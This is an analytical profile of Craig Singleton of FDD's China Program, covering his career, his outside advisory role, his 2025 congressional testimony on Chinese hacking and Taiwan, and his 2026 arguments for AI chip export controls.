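# Craig Singleton: from US Diplomat to Director of the FDD China Program

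## Career from government service to the FDD China Program

Craig Singleton is a former US diplomat who directs the China Program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute on national security and foreign policy. He writes about Taiwan and about how the Chinese state uses foreign universities, markets and technology. Congressional committees call him as an outside witness, and newspapers quote him and publish his articles. In *Transparency and Trust*, his written testimony of 12 March 2026 to the Senate committee that oversees education, Singleton listed his subjects as Chinese grand strategy, military-civil fusion, emerging technologies and the overlap between geopolitical rivalry and scientific research. In 2025, he testified on Taiwan and on threats inside the United States.

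Singleton appeals to congressional committees partly because members who are drafting a bill want a witness who will tell them what to put in it, and he does. FDD's *China Program* page promises "actionable policy options". He also has a government background, although there is little public record of it.

### The institute and its vocabulary

FDD was founded in 2001 and is a tax-exempt charity, with revenue of $23.9 million in 2023. It calls itself nonpartisan, though outside observers commonly call it neoconservative and pro-Israel. It became known for opposing the Obama administration's nuclear agreement with Iran. Its money comes largely from private donors, but the detailed figures are old. Tax filings show more than $20 million in contributions from 2008 to 2011, including $10.7 million from Home Depot co-founder Bernard Marcus, $3.6 million from investor Paul Singer and $1.5 million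 from casino owner Sheldon Adelson. These donations went to the institute as a whole and don't show who funds its China research.

FDD's stated policy is to take no money from foreign governments. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that the United Arab Emirates had sent $2.5 million to the Republican fundraiser Elliott Broidy, who passed it to FDD for a conference on Qatar. FDD said it had asked Broidy at the time whether he had links to foreign governments, and he had said no.

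FDD executives set up an associated advocacy organisation, FDD Action, in September 2019, and it registered to lobby that November. The split follows American tax law, which limits lobbying by charities but gives advocacy groups much more freedom to lobby. FDD publishes the research, and FDD Action briefs Congress on pending bills and endorses some of them.

The China Program draws on FDD's three larger centres, which cover military, economic and cyber power. Its subjects include illicit finance, supply chains, weapons proliferation, cyber threats and human rights. Its chairman is Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, whose appointment FDD announced in *Matthew Pottinger Named Chairman of China Program* (2021). FDD says Singleton leads the programme but does not explain how he and Pottinger divide the work.

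That work often refers to export controls, import controls and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Export controls ban the sale of listed goods and technology to foreign buyers, or require a licence for it. BIS, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces those on commercial technology such as chips. Singleton favours tight export controls on the advanced chips used for AI. Import controls keep listed foreign goods out of the home market or admit them on conditions. For example, a government may bar Chinese equipment from its telephone networks.

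Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining its civilian and defence economies so that technology from one serves the other. Singleton told the Senate committee that under this system Beijing expects students, universities, research institutes and private companies to contribute to national defence priorities. The policy complicates export controls because BIS decides many licences based on who the buyer is and how they will use the product, and a civilian buyer may share the technology with the military. The policy alone doesn't show how often Chinese firms and universities do this.

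### Education and government service

Singleton earned a bachelor's degree in political science from the University of Florida and a master's in international policy from Texas A&M University's Bush School of Government and Public Service. An older FDD staff biography, *Craig Singleton*, lists both degrees without years.

According to the same biography, Singleton spent more than a decade in "a series of sensitive national security roles", mostly focused on East Asia. He also briefed law enforcement, military personnel, foreign governments, congressional oversight committees and the White House on China's overseas military expansion, Chinese "malign influence" (Beijing's covert or coercive efforts to sway politics abroad) and North Korea.

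The word "diplomat" doesn't appear there. Two author notes from his early days at the institute do use it, *Craig Singleton* in The National Interest and another in The Daily Beast, so the label wasn't added later. It reappears in the newer text that several organisations now use, including CEPA, a Washington institute on European policy, and the 21st Century China Center, in the University of California San Diego profile *Craig Singleton*. Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy he advises, credits him on its own *Craig Singleton* page with "firsthand diplomatic experience" with China.

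The two versions also describe his government work somewhat differently. In the newer text, he worked on China, North Korea and the Indo-Pacific, with a particular emphasis on military-civil fusion and on AI and other emerging technologies. The older FDD text doesn't list AI or military-civil fusion among the subjects he briefed people on. The versions don't necessarily conflict, since people rewrite their biographies as their audiences change, and a decade of work on China would touch many subjects. But these texts don't show how much he dealt with AI or chips while in office, which would be useful to know given what he now argues about them.

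None of the biographies names a department, embassy, rank or year. "Diplomat" usually suggests the State Department, but none of them mentions it. No official or first-hand source has turned up with these details, and in the introduction to his Senate testimony Singleton described his current research but not his government posts. The newer biographies credit him with "nearly two decades" of experience in national security and US-China relations. That figure presumably combines his years in government and at FDD, and it gives no start or end date.

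The gap matters less for his published arguments than it would for a memoir, because his Senate testimony relies on footnoted public material that readers can check, such as Education Department data, congressional reports and his own earlier research. It matters more when a host introduces him as a former insider, since the public has no way to judge what his inside experience was.

### From adjunct fellow to senior director

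Singleton started at FDD as an adjunct fellow, a title that think tanks generally give to outside affiliates. He also contributed to FDD's Center on Military and Political Power, according to The National Interest's note, and The Daily Beast's note called him an "adjunct China fellow". Neither note is dated.

The year Singleton joined FDD is uncertain because no announcement of his arrival has surfaced. He was writing for FDD by 9 December 2021, when it published his monograph on Chinese ties with American universities. FDD's July 2021 press release on Pottinger doesn't mention Singleton, but the release wasn't about him, so the omission is weak evidence about when he joined.

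He then became a senior fellow. The Washington Institute's *Craig Singleton*, an author page at a Middle East think tank, lists him as "senior China fellow" and is also undated. Comparing copies of the same biography suggests the order of his next steps. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Craig Singleton* page matches the older FDD biography almost word for word but lacks the clause naming him director of the China Program. FDD most likely added that clause when it promoted him. The Vandenberg Coalition's *Craig Singleton* page has the later wording, which includes the directorship.

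The dates are firmer from 2024. On 7 August that year, FDD published a readout of a staff trip to Taiwan, and its *Matthew Pottinger* page lists Singleton as one of the four authors, without his title. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Craig Singleton*, a speaker biography for a 2025 event, gives his title as senior director. The cover of his March 2026 testimony has the full form, "Senior Director and Senior Fellow, China Program". He was therefore promoted from senior fellow to director sometime between his time as an adjunct and 2025, and the public biographies don't narrow the date further.

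### Outside roles

Singleton's outside position with the most bearing on his policy work is at Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington advisory firm founded in 2013. Beacon Global Strategies (2025) announced on 12 February 2025 that he was joining as a senior adviser, alongside a former House Foreign Affairs Committee staff member and a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology. The firm presented the three hires as an expansion of its "economic security" business, which helps companies cope with export controls, investment screening and other national security rules. On its staff page, Beacon describes Singleton as helping clients "understand and mitigate risks".

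In January 2026, Beacon expanded further in this market by opening a practice devoted to export controls and industrial strategy and hiring Kevin Kurland, a former senior BIS official, as an adviser (Semicon Leaders Asia, *Beacon Global Strategies Launches New Export Control Practice*, 2026). No source places Singleton in that practice.

Work of this kind is common among Washington policy experts and is normally paid, though Beacon has published neither Singleton's terms nor the names of any clients he advises. Readers would want to know about the role before weighing his testimony on export rules, because Beacon's clients pay for help understanding those rules. A company that sells chips to China loses revenue when the rules tighten, while a company that competes with Chinese suppliers may gain, and an advisory firm has more to sell whenever the rules get more complicated. If Singleton had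 a financial interest, it could therefore favor either tighter or looser rules, and the role alone doesn't reveal which. There is no evidence that a client shaped anything he wrote or said. He was also working on Chinese influence and technology acquisition well before Beacon announced his appointment, which counts against the idea that the job produced his views.

House rules require a witness from outside government to file a résumé and a disclosure statement before testifying. A form filed by another witness and published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) covers contracts and payments from the previous 36 months, including the amount and country of origin of each, and extends to organisations that the witness serves as a fiduciary. Singleton's own form has not turned up, so it is unknown whether he declared the Beacon role to a House committee. The House rule does not bind Senate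 committees, and the cover and introduction of his March 2026 Senate testimony name only FDD.

His biographies also list the two jobs separately. Beacon's announcement and staff page don't mention FDD. The Chamber of Commerce, CEPA and San Diego texts mention his teaching but not Beacon. Some of these may predate the appointment, and short speaker notes often omit details for no particular reason. Still, someone who looks him up in one place will probably learn about only one of the two jobs.

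According to the same three biographies, he lectures at Stanford University on Chinese grand strategy, meaning the Chinese leadership's long-range aims and the means it uses to reach them. The biographies don't include the department or the years. He also sits on the advisory board of the Vandenberg Coalition, a conservative foreign policy network. The Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, has a profile page for him, but it lists no role, so he may not hold a position there.

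### In the press

Reporters seek Singleton's comments and editors publish his own articles, according to FDD's log of its staff's media appearances. On 12 November 2025, FDD recorded his appearance in a Politico item on US-China military talks, *Beijing wants more Pentagon convos* (2025). He and Duncan Lazarow wrote an article on Chinese military robots and a possible invasion of Taiwan, which FDD's *Cross-strait relations* page dates to 15 May 2026. Three days later, FDD logged his appearance in The New York Times, under *Trump's Taiwan Gambit is Already a Gift to China* (2026), and The Washington Post ran his opinion article on the same subject.

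After a trip to China, President Trump told Fox News that he was holding a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan "in abeyance" and that the package was a "very good negotiating chip". In the Post article *Trump plays a dangerous game, bargaining with Taiwan's defense* (2026), Singleton agreed with Trump's aim of avoiding a war over Taiwan but argued that withholding the weapons, or threatening to, does not make war less likely.

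In 2017, reporters described dissent inside FDD over what some staff saw as a turn towards Trump, but Singleton criticised the president by name in a national newspaper. Two months before the Post article, he had also praised the administration, telling the Senate committee that its new database of foreign money in universities was "an important step forward".

He wrote for the Post again on 27 July 2026. In *Trump's unpredictability and China's bullying force a reaction in Asia*, he argued that Asian governments no longer assume the United States will lead the response to a crisis and are making their own preparations. His examples included Japan's largest military build-up since the Second World War, Indian arms exports to regional partners and joint sea patrols in Southeast Asia. The Post identified him as "a former U.S. diplomat" and as senior director of the China Program, the most recent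 dated confirmation of his title.

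## Testimony in 2025 on threats inside the United States and on Taiwan

Singleton testified to Congress at least four times between February 2024 and March 2026:

- **15 February 2024**, House Committee on Energy and Commerce: protecting communications networks from foreign adversaries.
- **5 March 2025**, House Committee on Homeland Security: Chinese hacking and American dependence on Chinese technology.
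- **7 October 2025**, Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on East Asia: Chinese pressure on Taiwan.
- **12 March 2026**, the Senate committee that oversees education: foreign money in American universities.

Singleton made much the same argument about American infrastructure in March 2025 and about Taiwan in October. He said that Beijing spends years building up ways to disrupt an opponent, and that much of the damage then comes from the opponent's doubts about what still works.

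### Sabotage and dependence in the United States

The transcript of the March hearing, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Countering Threats Posed by the Chinese Communist Party to U.S. National Security* (2025), is dated 5 March on its cover but 5 February in a heading inside. The February date is a mistake, because members entered a CNN story of 1 March into the record. Rush Doshi, a former White House official for China and Taiwan who testified alongside Singleton, also used the March date in *Threats from PRC Cyber Actors and Transnational Criminal Groups* (2025).

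Singleton told the committee that Chinese hackers break into American networks, that Chinese firms make the country dependent on their equipment, and that Beijing puts the profits into its military. His main examples were three state-backed hacking campaigns known as Salt, Volt and Flax Typhoon. He said the hackers steal data and also plant malicious code and keep back doors open so that they can disrupt the networks later. More than a year after the breaches became public, the hackers still had near-persistent access to American telecommunications networks, and Washington had yet to impose any meaningful penalty.

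The sabotage claim needs more evidence than the theft claim, because a spy and a saboteur may use the same methods to break in. A table in Singleton's written statement lists twelve Chinese intrusions from 2018 to 2024, mostly against targets that a thief or a spy would choose, such as State Department email, aircraft engine designs, Navy contractors' data and pandemic relief funds.

Doshi had better evidence of preparation for sabotage. He quoted a joint assessment by American agencies and their closest intelligence partners that Chinese hackers were seeking positions from which to attack infrastructure in a major crisis. He also quoted Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, who argued that spying was not the motive because the Volt Typhoon hackers had targeted sectors such as water systems and civilian airports, which have very little intelligence value.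 Her argument about purpose is good, but it does not establish how much damage the access would allow or whether Beijing would risk using it.

Singleton also pointed to the risk from Chinese equipment in the United States, including port cranes, drones, grid batteries and LiDAR, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser light. His written testimony put the world market share of the drone maker DJI at 90 per cent, the LiDAR maker Hesai at 47 per cent and the battery maker CATL at 38 per cent. He argued that in a crisis Beijing could withhold supplies, raise prices or tamper with the devices, and that even the suspicion of tampering could slow an American response.

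These are shares of global sales, so they don't show how much of an American port or power grid would stop working without Chinese parts. If suspicion alone weakens a response, public warnings about Chinese equipment also add to the harm unless someone inspects or replaces the equipment.

Singleton asked Congress to ban government purchases of high-risk Chinese technology and to restrict its use in critical infrastructure through what he called "cyber quarantines". He also wanted the government to screen American investment in China. He backed tighter chip controls against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and a coalition of Western firms to sell an alternative to its equipment. He also proposed restrictions on former defence and intelligence officials, who can currently keep their security clearances while working for Chinese companies.

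Representative Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican, asked how to build on the president's tariffs. Singleton answered that tariffs, unlike sanctions, "bite overnight", and that China's reliance on exports made it vulnerable to them. He wanted them to work alongside other "pillars to the economic statecraft", namely sanctions, investment screening and export bans covering whole sectors. The aim was to change Chinese behaviour, for example on fentanyl. But he didn't say how much change would be enough for Washington to ease the pressure, and without knowing that, Beijing has less reason to make concessions. In October he faulted several administrations for not defining the outcome they wanted in Asia, a criticism that also applies to his answer on tariffs.

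The witnesses agreed that the threat was serious but differed over who should act. Doshi wanted to bar technology companies that sell to the US government from operating in China, partly because Microsoft had given Beijing access to its source code. He also wanted more staff for offensive hacking and security rules for private companies, which he said have little incentive to upgrade their defences. Singleton preferred to give companies incentives to hire and train staff, and to share more threat intelligence with them. Doshi's case looks stronger because William Evanina, a former head of US counterintelligence, told the committee that private companies own 85 to 90 per cent of critical infrastructure, and Singleton didn't explain why incentives would be enough to make them protect it.

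Democrats pressed the panel on the Trump administration's staff cuts at CISA, the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks. Doshi said the cuts were coming at the wrong time. Singleton, who had just called for urgent action against hackers, said that having the right personnel mattered but that he was no expert on the agency or its cuts. He suggested relying less on the federal government.

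Michael Pillsbury, a longtime China analyst, wanted the committee to rank its priorities. When the acting chairman asked about TikTok, Singleton said he couldn't think of a more pernicious threat. Pillsbury agreed that breaking the app's connection to the Communist Party was important but said many other things mattered more. Pillsbury's position was stronger, since Singleton's own testimony was mostly about hackers in telephone networks and Chinese equipment in infrastructure, threats that are hard to rank below TikTok.

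After the hearing, Mark Green, chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, sent Singleton eleven questions about how to deter intrusions into infrastructure, how Taiwan could protect its networks and how American firms could compete with Huawei. Under each question, the committee printed a note that it had received no response by publication. It printed the same note under every question to Pillsbury and Evanina.

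### The argument about Taiwan

In October, Singleton (2025) argued in *Combatting PRC Illegal, Coercive, Aggressive, and Deceptive Behavior in the Indo-Pacific* that China would rather wear Taiwan down than invade it. An invasion would be dangerous because China's military has little experience of large-scale sea or air combat. Pressure short of war, or "gray zone" activity, is cheaper, deniable and reversible. In his account, Beijing hopes the Taiwanese will lose faith in their government and in American help and conclude that resistance is futile.

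Singleton didn't rule out an attack. He called China's pressure on Taiwan a "bridge strategy" that would last until China could credibly threaten a quick invasion, and noted that Xi Jinping had told the military to be ready by 2027. He also warned that more ships and aircraft around the island raise the risk of a collision that could grow into a crisis.

Singleton's best figures are for Chinese aircraft, which he said crossed the median line, an informal boundary down the Taiwan Strait, on more than 300 days in 2023, compared with a handful before 2020. In the four months before the hearing, monthly incursions never averaged fewer than 400. Senator Chris Coons, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, described a similar trend in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Combating the People's Republic of China's Illegal, Coercive, Aggressive, and Deceptive Behavior* (2026). He said there were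 more than 1,700 flights in 2023 and more than 3,000 in 2024, and that the 2025 total had already passed the 2024 total with three months left in the year.

Singleton gave less evidence for the other kinds of pressure. He described a maritime militia, nominally civilian but under military command, that harasses Taiwanese vessels. He also listed Chinese bans on Taiwanese goods from pineapples to petrochemicals. He did not say how many incidents there had been or how much the lost trade was worth. He cited research that even modest disinformation campaigns can shift Taiwanese opinion, but did not say how far opinion had moved.

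### Energy as the weak point

Singleton considered energy Taiwan's greatest weakness. The island imports about 98 per cent of its primary energy and generates roughly half of its electricity from liquefied natural gas. It stores about ten days' worth of gas and less than 40 days' worth of coal.

China could therefore harm Taiwan without declaring a blockade. It might start by demanding safety inspections or special permits for gas tankers. Insurers could then raise their premiums or stop covering the route, and shipping companies would stay away. Beijing could also press suppliers to delay or redirect cargoes. Small cyberattacks and rumours of blackouts would add to the alarm, and Taiwan's government would face pressure to end the crisis quickly.

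FDD ran this scenario in tabletop exercises in Taiwan, Europe and the United States, with participants playing the governments and companies involved. Coons and the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Pete Ricketts, led one with Singleton in May 2025. Singleton also played China in a game against Senator Tammy Duckworth, and told her at the hearing that the campaign had cost him very little.

An exercise like this can show that a sequence of events is plausible, but not how likely it is. The institute making the argument also ran this game, and its witness played the attacker. Ricketts said he and Coons had introduced the Taiwan Energy Security and Anti-Embargo Act because of the exercise's lessons. The act would support American gas exports to Taiwan and cooperation on nuclear energy.

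### What he asked Congress to do

Singleton argued that ships and missiles offer little protection against this kind of pressure, and that Taiwan needs to be able to absorb disruption and recover quickly. He made six recommendations:

- **Energy supply:** sign long-term contracts for American gas, expand storage and consider a Taiwanese tanker fleet.
- **Infrastructure:** strengthen the grid, gas terminals and control systems, and practise restoring power together.
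- **Nuclear power:** consider extending the life of existing reactors and building new ones.
- **Shipping:** prepare insurance backstops, put some ships under US or allied flags in a crisis and signal a willingness to escort convoys.
- **Sanctions:** publish them in advance and have them take effect automatically once China crosses set thresholds.
- **Diplomacy:** press Qatar and other suppliers to keep delivering.

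American gas would make Taiwan less vulnerable to pressure on Qatar, but the tankers would still have to get past Chinese ships. Larger reserves and nuclear power would help more if deliveries stopped, although Singleton acknowledged that nuclear power is politically sensitive in Taiwan and would take years to make a difference.

Ricketts asked whether writing the sanctions into law would reveal American plans. Singleton said it wouldn't, because deterrence depends on consistent messages. He thought allies could join a common framework, with some exceptions, much as they had joined the Biden administration's controls on chipmaking tools.

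A harder problem with automatic sanctions is that Beijing would know from a published threshold exactly how far it could go, and Singleton had described Chinese pressure as carefully designed to stay below American red lines. A very low threshold would help, but allies might then have to impose costly sanctions over a single delayed tanker. Singleton didn't say where the thresholds should be.

### Other views at the hearing

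The other two witnesses agreed with much of Singleton's assessment but had different priorities. Raymond Powell, who runs SeaLight, a group that tracks Chinese activity at sea, wanted governments to publish evidence of Chinese harassment quickly. He credited this approach with rallying the Philippine public. On Taiwan, he mainly feared that China would announce new safety rules for gas tankers, turn one back and then perhaps another, which is similar to Singleton's scenario but on a smaller scale. He didn't expect a large quarantine or blockade.

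Ely Ratner, the Pentagon's senior official for the Indo-Pacific under Biden, put more weight on military strength. He wanted timely arms sales to Taiwan, responses prepared for specific crises and a defence pact among the United States, Japan, Australia and the Philippines. He said Washington had been too cautious, noting that Beijing had rarely escalated when the United States pushed back firmly alongside its allies. Singleton agreed that China's leaders avoid risk. He added that China depends on imported food and energy and that its weak economy is vulnerable to sanctions.

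Coons criticised the Trump administration for withholding weapons from Taiwan and refusing to let its president pass through the United States. Singleton was more forthcoming about the administration than he had been in March. In his written statement, he said that mixed signals, including reported delays in arms deliveries and the cancelled stop in New York, had raised questions about American resolve.

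### Pressure or preparation for war?

The strongest challenge to Singleton's thesis at the hearing was a different interpretation of China's military activity around Taiwan. Coons warned that China might be creating so much of it that nobody could tell an exercise from a real invasion. He cited Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the region, who regards the exercises as rehearsals. If Paparo is right, China is preparing to use force whether or not Taiwanese morale holds, and Taiwan's ability to defeat an attack matters more than Singleton's emphasis suggests.

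The flight counts can't settle this, since flights would increase under either reading. Evidence about morale would be more useful, because Beijing's plan, as Singleton describes it, depends on Taiwanese confidence falling. He offered no polling to show that it has. Ricketts said that under President Lai, Taiwan was doing more national planning and holding civil defence exercises, which suggests that the pressure may be strengthening resistance. If the pressure keeps failing, Beijing would have to accept the failure or use force, so Singleton's "bridge" could lead to the war that Paparo's forces are preparing for.

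Both senators' views were closer to Singleton's on what is likely to happen first. Ricketts thought planners were right to prepare for an invasion but that pressure might be the more immediate risk. Coons thought steady, gradual pressure was much more likely than a full-scale invasion.

Even if an invasion is less likely than a pressure campaign, it could be the greater danger if it did enough damage. At the March hearing, Representative Michael McCaul said the chipmaker TSMC had told him that an invasion would shut down 90 per cent of the world's advanced chip manufacturing. Fuel reserves and a stronger grid would help Taiwan through a blockade as well as a pressure campaign, but they wouldn't stop a landing. None of Singleton's six recommendations covers weapons, although he urged Taiwan to spend more on defence and, in May 2026, argued publicly against withholding American arms.

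## The case for chip export controls in the AI competition with China

Singleton made his case for chip controls on 16 April 2026, in a briefing call held by FDD Action, FDD's advocacy affiliate. He spoke alongside Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, who had advised the State Department on China and technology. The published summary, FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), quotes each man on some points and credits others to both. Fedasiuk supplied much of the technical detail. Singleton's own remarks are mostly about strategy, including what the controls are for, how Congress should judge them and why presidents shouldn't bargain with them.

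### Compute and the machines behind it

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from advanced chips in data centres. "In the AI race, compute is power," Singleton said. According to the briefing's estimates, running one copy of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had recently unveiled, takes 25 to 50 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at about $35,000 each, or roughly $0.9 million to $1.75 million of hardware. The whole project may use as many as 100,000 chips.

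Governments can restrict chips more easily than software because chips are physical goods and very few companies can make the best ones. Fedasiuk said China needs three things to produce AI chips at scale: high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging (which joins memory and processor into one unit) and logic chips, which are the processors. He thought Washington had little direct leverage over memory and packaging, where Chinese companies are making progress. It has more leverage over logic chips because manufacturers print them with lithography machines that come almost exclusively from the Dutch company ASML.

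The briefing put 2025 shipments at about 800,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and about five million Nvidia Blackwells, or roughly six Blackwells for every 910C. The gap in computing power is wider because a Blackwell is much more capable than a 910C.

The 800,000 figure for Huawei is uncertain. The Trump administration has estimated that Huawei can make only 200,000 Ascend chips a year, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. Huawei may have shipped more chips than it made by drawing on stock or foreign suppliers. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said in a December 2025 letter, published with the committee's *Moolenaar* (2025), that the available evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea. If he is right, the 800,000 figure overstates what Chinese factories can make,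 and some of China's apparent progress came from a gap in the export controls.

More chips don't guarantee more users. Fedasiuk described four AI races: building the best model, getting businesses and armed forces to use AI, spreading it around the world and coping with shocks. He said the United States was clearly ahead in the first. But Chinese models' share of global use, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models process), rose from about 1 per cent in 2025 to about 30 per cent in 2026, although China had a fraction of America's chips.

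The briefers explained that Chinese labs give away small and mid-sized models that run on a customer's own hardware and are good enough for perhaps 70 to 80 per cent of a desk worker's job. Chip controls may therefore hold back China's best models without much reducing the popularity of its smaller ones. Both men accepted that blocking chips wouldn't be enough and wanted Washington to help allies adopt American AI as well.

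### Friction and time

Singleton told Congress not to expect perfect controls and to ask instead whether they create "strategic friction for Beijing and strategic time for the U.S." In practice, that means China pays more, settles for weaker chips and takes longer to assemble and update large computing clusters.

This is a sensible standard for a policy that some will always evade, but it needs a number, since almost any restriction causes some friction. The briefing didn't estimate how many months or years the controls have delayed China. Outside estimates don't isolate the effect of the controls. The Atlantic Council estimates that China's chipmaking lags by five to fifteen years, but some of that lag would exist without any controls.

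In the briefing, the purpose of the extra time is to keep the American lead. FDD Action's summary includes no comment from Singleton on AI safety or the danger of people losing control of AI systems, though someone worried about either might also want the extra time.

### What smuggling shows

On 19 March 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment over a scheme to smuggle more than $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. FDD Action also cited a Reuters report that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Both briefers took these cases as evidence that the controls work, because China wouldn't need a black market if it could buy the chips openly.

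Smuggling shows that Chinese buyers want the chips and that the controls get in their way, but not how much the controls slow China down. Every chip that gets through shortens the delay. At the briefing's price of $35,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy about 70,000 Blackwells, though the real number could be quite different because servers contain other parts and may hold older chips. A shipment of 70,000 would be less than a tenth of Huawei's 2025 shipments but not far short of the upper estimate for the whole Mythos project. A single smuggling ring could therefore help one lab a great deal while adding little to China's total supply.

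Chinese firms also had legal, or seemingly legal, ways to buy high-end AI components. In May 2026, the Commerce Department acknowledged that its suspension of a Biden-era rule had let Chinese firms buy these components without a licence for more than a year, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026), a brief by Singleton's colleague Jack Burnham. If smuggling went on while that route was open, a black market is weaker evidence of tight controls than the briefers suggested.

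In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) described how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because the company was Singaporean on paper. Its anchor customer was Alibaba, the Chinese technology group.

Nobody has published a reliable total of the AI chips diverted to China. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a remark quoted in a CyberScoop op-ed. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he had probably become aware around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China. Senators repeatedly asked how many had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire called Huang's answers evasive.

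The briefers wanted better enforcement regardless of the total. They said BIS lacked technical staff, insiders had too little reason to report violations, and companies could treat fines as a business cost. FDD Action backed four House bills to address these problems, including one to give investigators more time to bring cases.

### Allies and the MATCH Act

"Export controls only bite if China can't shop around," Singleton said. If American firms stop selling a tool while Dutch or Japanese firms keep selling it, the American firms lose sales and China still gets the tool. He saw the MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) as a direct response to this problem.

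The bill deals mainly with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. China can't buy the more advanced extreme ultraviolet machines, but its chipmakers imported hundreds of older DUV machines from the Netherlands in 2023 and 2024. Their engineers then found that they could print finer circuits by running each wafer through the machine several times, a technique called multi-patterning. The technique is wasteful, and Huawei's yield of usable chips can be as low as 20 per cent of the yield at Taiwan's TSMC. Even so, by the briefing's estimate, multi-patterning could give China the millions of logic chips it needs to compete from 2027.

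As it stood in April, the bill would have made it illegal to service DUV machines already in China and tightened export rules on the most capable models. Washington would claim authority over the Dutch machines because they contain American technology. Each machine costs about $100 million and needs constant attention from ASML's engineers, so Huawei's fleet could become obsolete within a few years without servicing. Fedasiuk called stopping sales and servicing "our only way of hamstringing Huawei in the near future".

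His forecast assumes that Chinese engineers couldn't keep the machines running themselves, but they have already got more out of the machines than most people thought possible. It also depends on Dutch and Japanese cooperation. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the Western system of technology controls during the Cold War. CoCom's list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. A ban centred on one company's machines should be easier to police than a long list of goods. But ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch government has a reason to resist.

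### Copying models and renting chips

Chinese labs can also benefit from American chips without importing any. In distillation, developers train a model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost. Singleton wanted Congress to treat distillation as a way around the export controls, not as a separate issue. FDD Action supported the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283).

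He has a point about the effect, but that effect also weakens the case for chip controls, because the better copying works, the less the controls delay China. Stopping copying also takes different tools. Customs officers can seize a server, but distillation may look like ordinary chatbot use, so the companies that run the models have to detect it. Chip controls would still have some effect even if copying worked well, since a lab needs chips to serve a copied model to millions of users.

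A simpler option for a Chinese company is to rent Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called such access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. FDD Action's list of priorities in April didn't name the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department tools to stop such access.

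### Self-reliance and lost sales

Critics think the delay is not worth the revenue and influence the United States gives up. When Nvidia loses a Chinese customer, it has less money for research, and Huawei may gain both the sale and the experience. Chinese labs meanwhile learn to do more with fewer chips. If the critics are right, the American advantage shrinks as Chinese suppliers improve.

ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, made the commercial case for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). It said that sales of the H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell, would take money from Chinese competitors, pay for American research and keep leading Chinese AI firms reliant on American technology. Other critics of the controls add that they provoked Chinese restrictions on rare earths and sped up the self-sufficiency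 they were supposed to prevent, an argument that the Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* summarizes and rejects.

Both briefers answered that Xi Jinping's drive for technological independence predated nearly all American controls. Beijing has also turned down American chips when it could have had more. In November 2025, after a truce with Washington over export controls, it banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to a Burnham brief listed on FDD's *Nvidia* page. This is good evidence against the hope of keeping China dependent on American suppliers.

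The chronology doesn't settle whether the controls made China move faster. A government that already wants its own chip industry may still spend more on it once foreign supplies look unsafe. Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* says the controls have undoubtedly helped American AI, even if they hurried China towards independence. That seems the most plausible reading, and it is compatible with Singleton's standard as long as the controls delay China more than they speed it up.

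On lost revenue, the briefers said that supply limited Nvidia's sales, since American and allied customers couldn't get enough chips. Fedasiuk called it "a fool's errand" to sell compute to Chinese labs that would use it to compete with American ones. CSIS's *Export Controls* describes analysts' related concern that making H200s for China would use up capacity needed for American customers. The supply argument is strong while the shortage lasts, but if supply catches up with demand, lost Chinese sales become a real cost, and a ban written into law would still be in force.

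### Bargaining over chips

Singleton's last argument was about who should set the limits. With President Trump due in Beijing in May, he warned that once controls become "transactional", a long-term advantage can turn into "a short-term diplomatic giveaway", which he called "superpower suicide". Fedasiuk said Congress strengthens the American position when it sets a floor for negotiations.

This is hard to reconcile with Singleton's 2025 call to use export bans to change Chinese behaviour, which would work only if Washington were willing to ease the bans in return. He could treat chips as too valuable to trade, but then chip controls would give American negotiators no leverage.

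The H200 decision shows why he was worried. Since 2022, American policy had been to keep "as large of a lead as possible", as McGuire put it in a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) expert roundup. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China and that the government would take 25 per cent of the revenue. Burnham described the chip as six times more powerful than the other American chips then allowed to be sold there. FDD logged Singleton's appearance the next day in Deutsche Welle's *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China* (2025).

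The January 2026 rule implemented the decision through case-by-case licences. CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, found that only the H200 and AMD's MI325X fell under both the rule and the accompanying 25 per cent tariff. Former officials warned that the system would add a lot of work for the Commerce Department and rely on Chinese buyers to be honest about their customers, according to Reuters' *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

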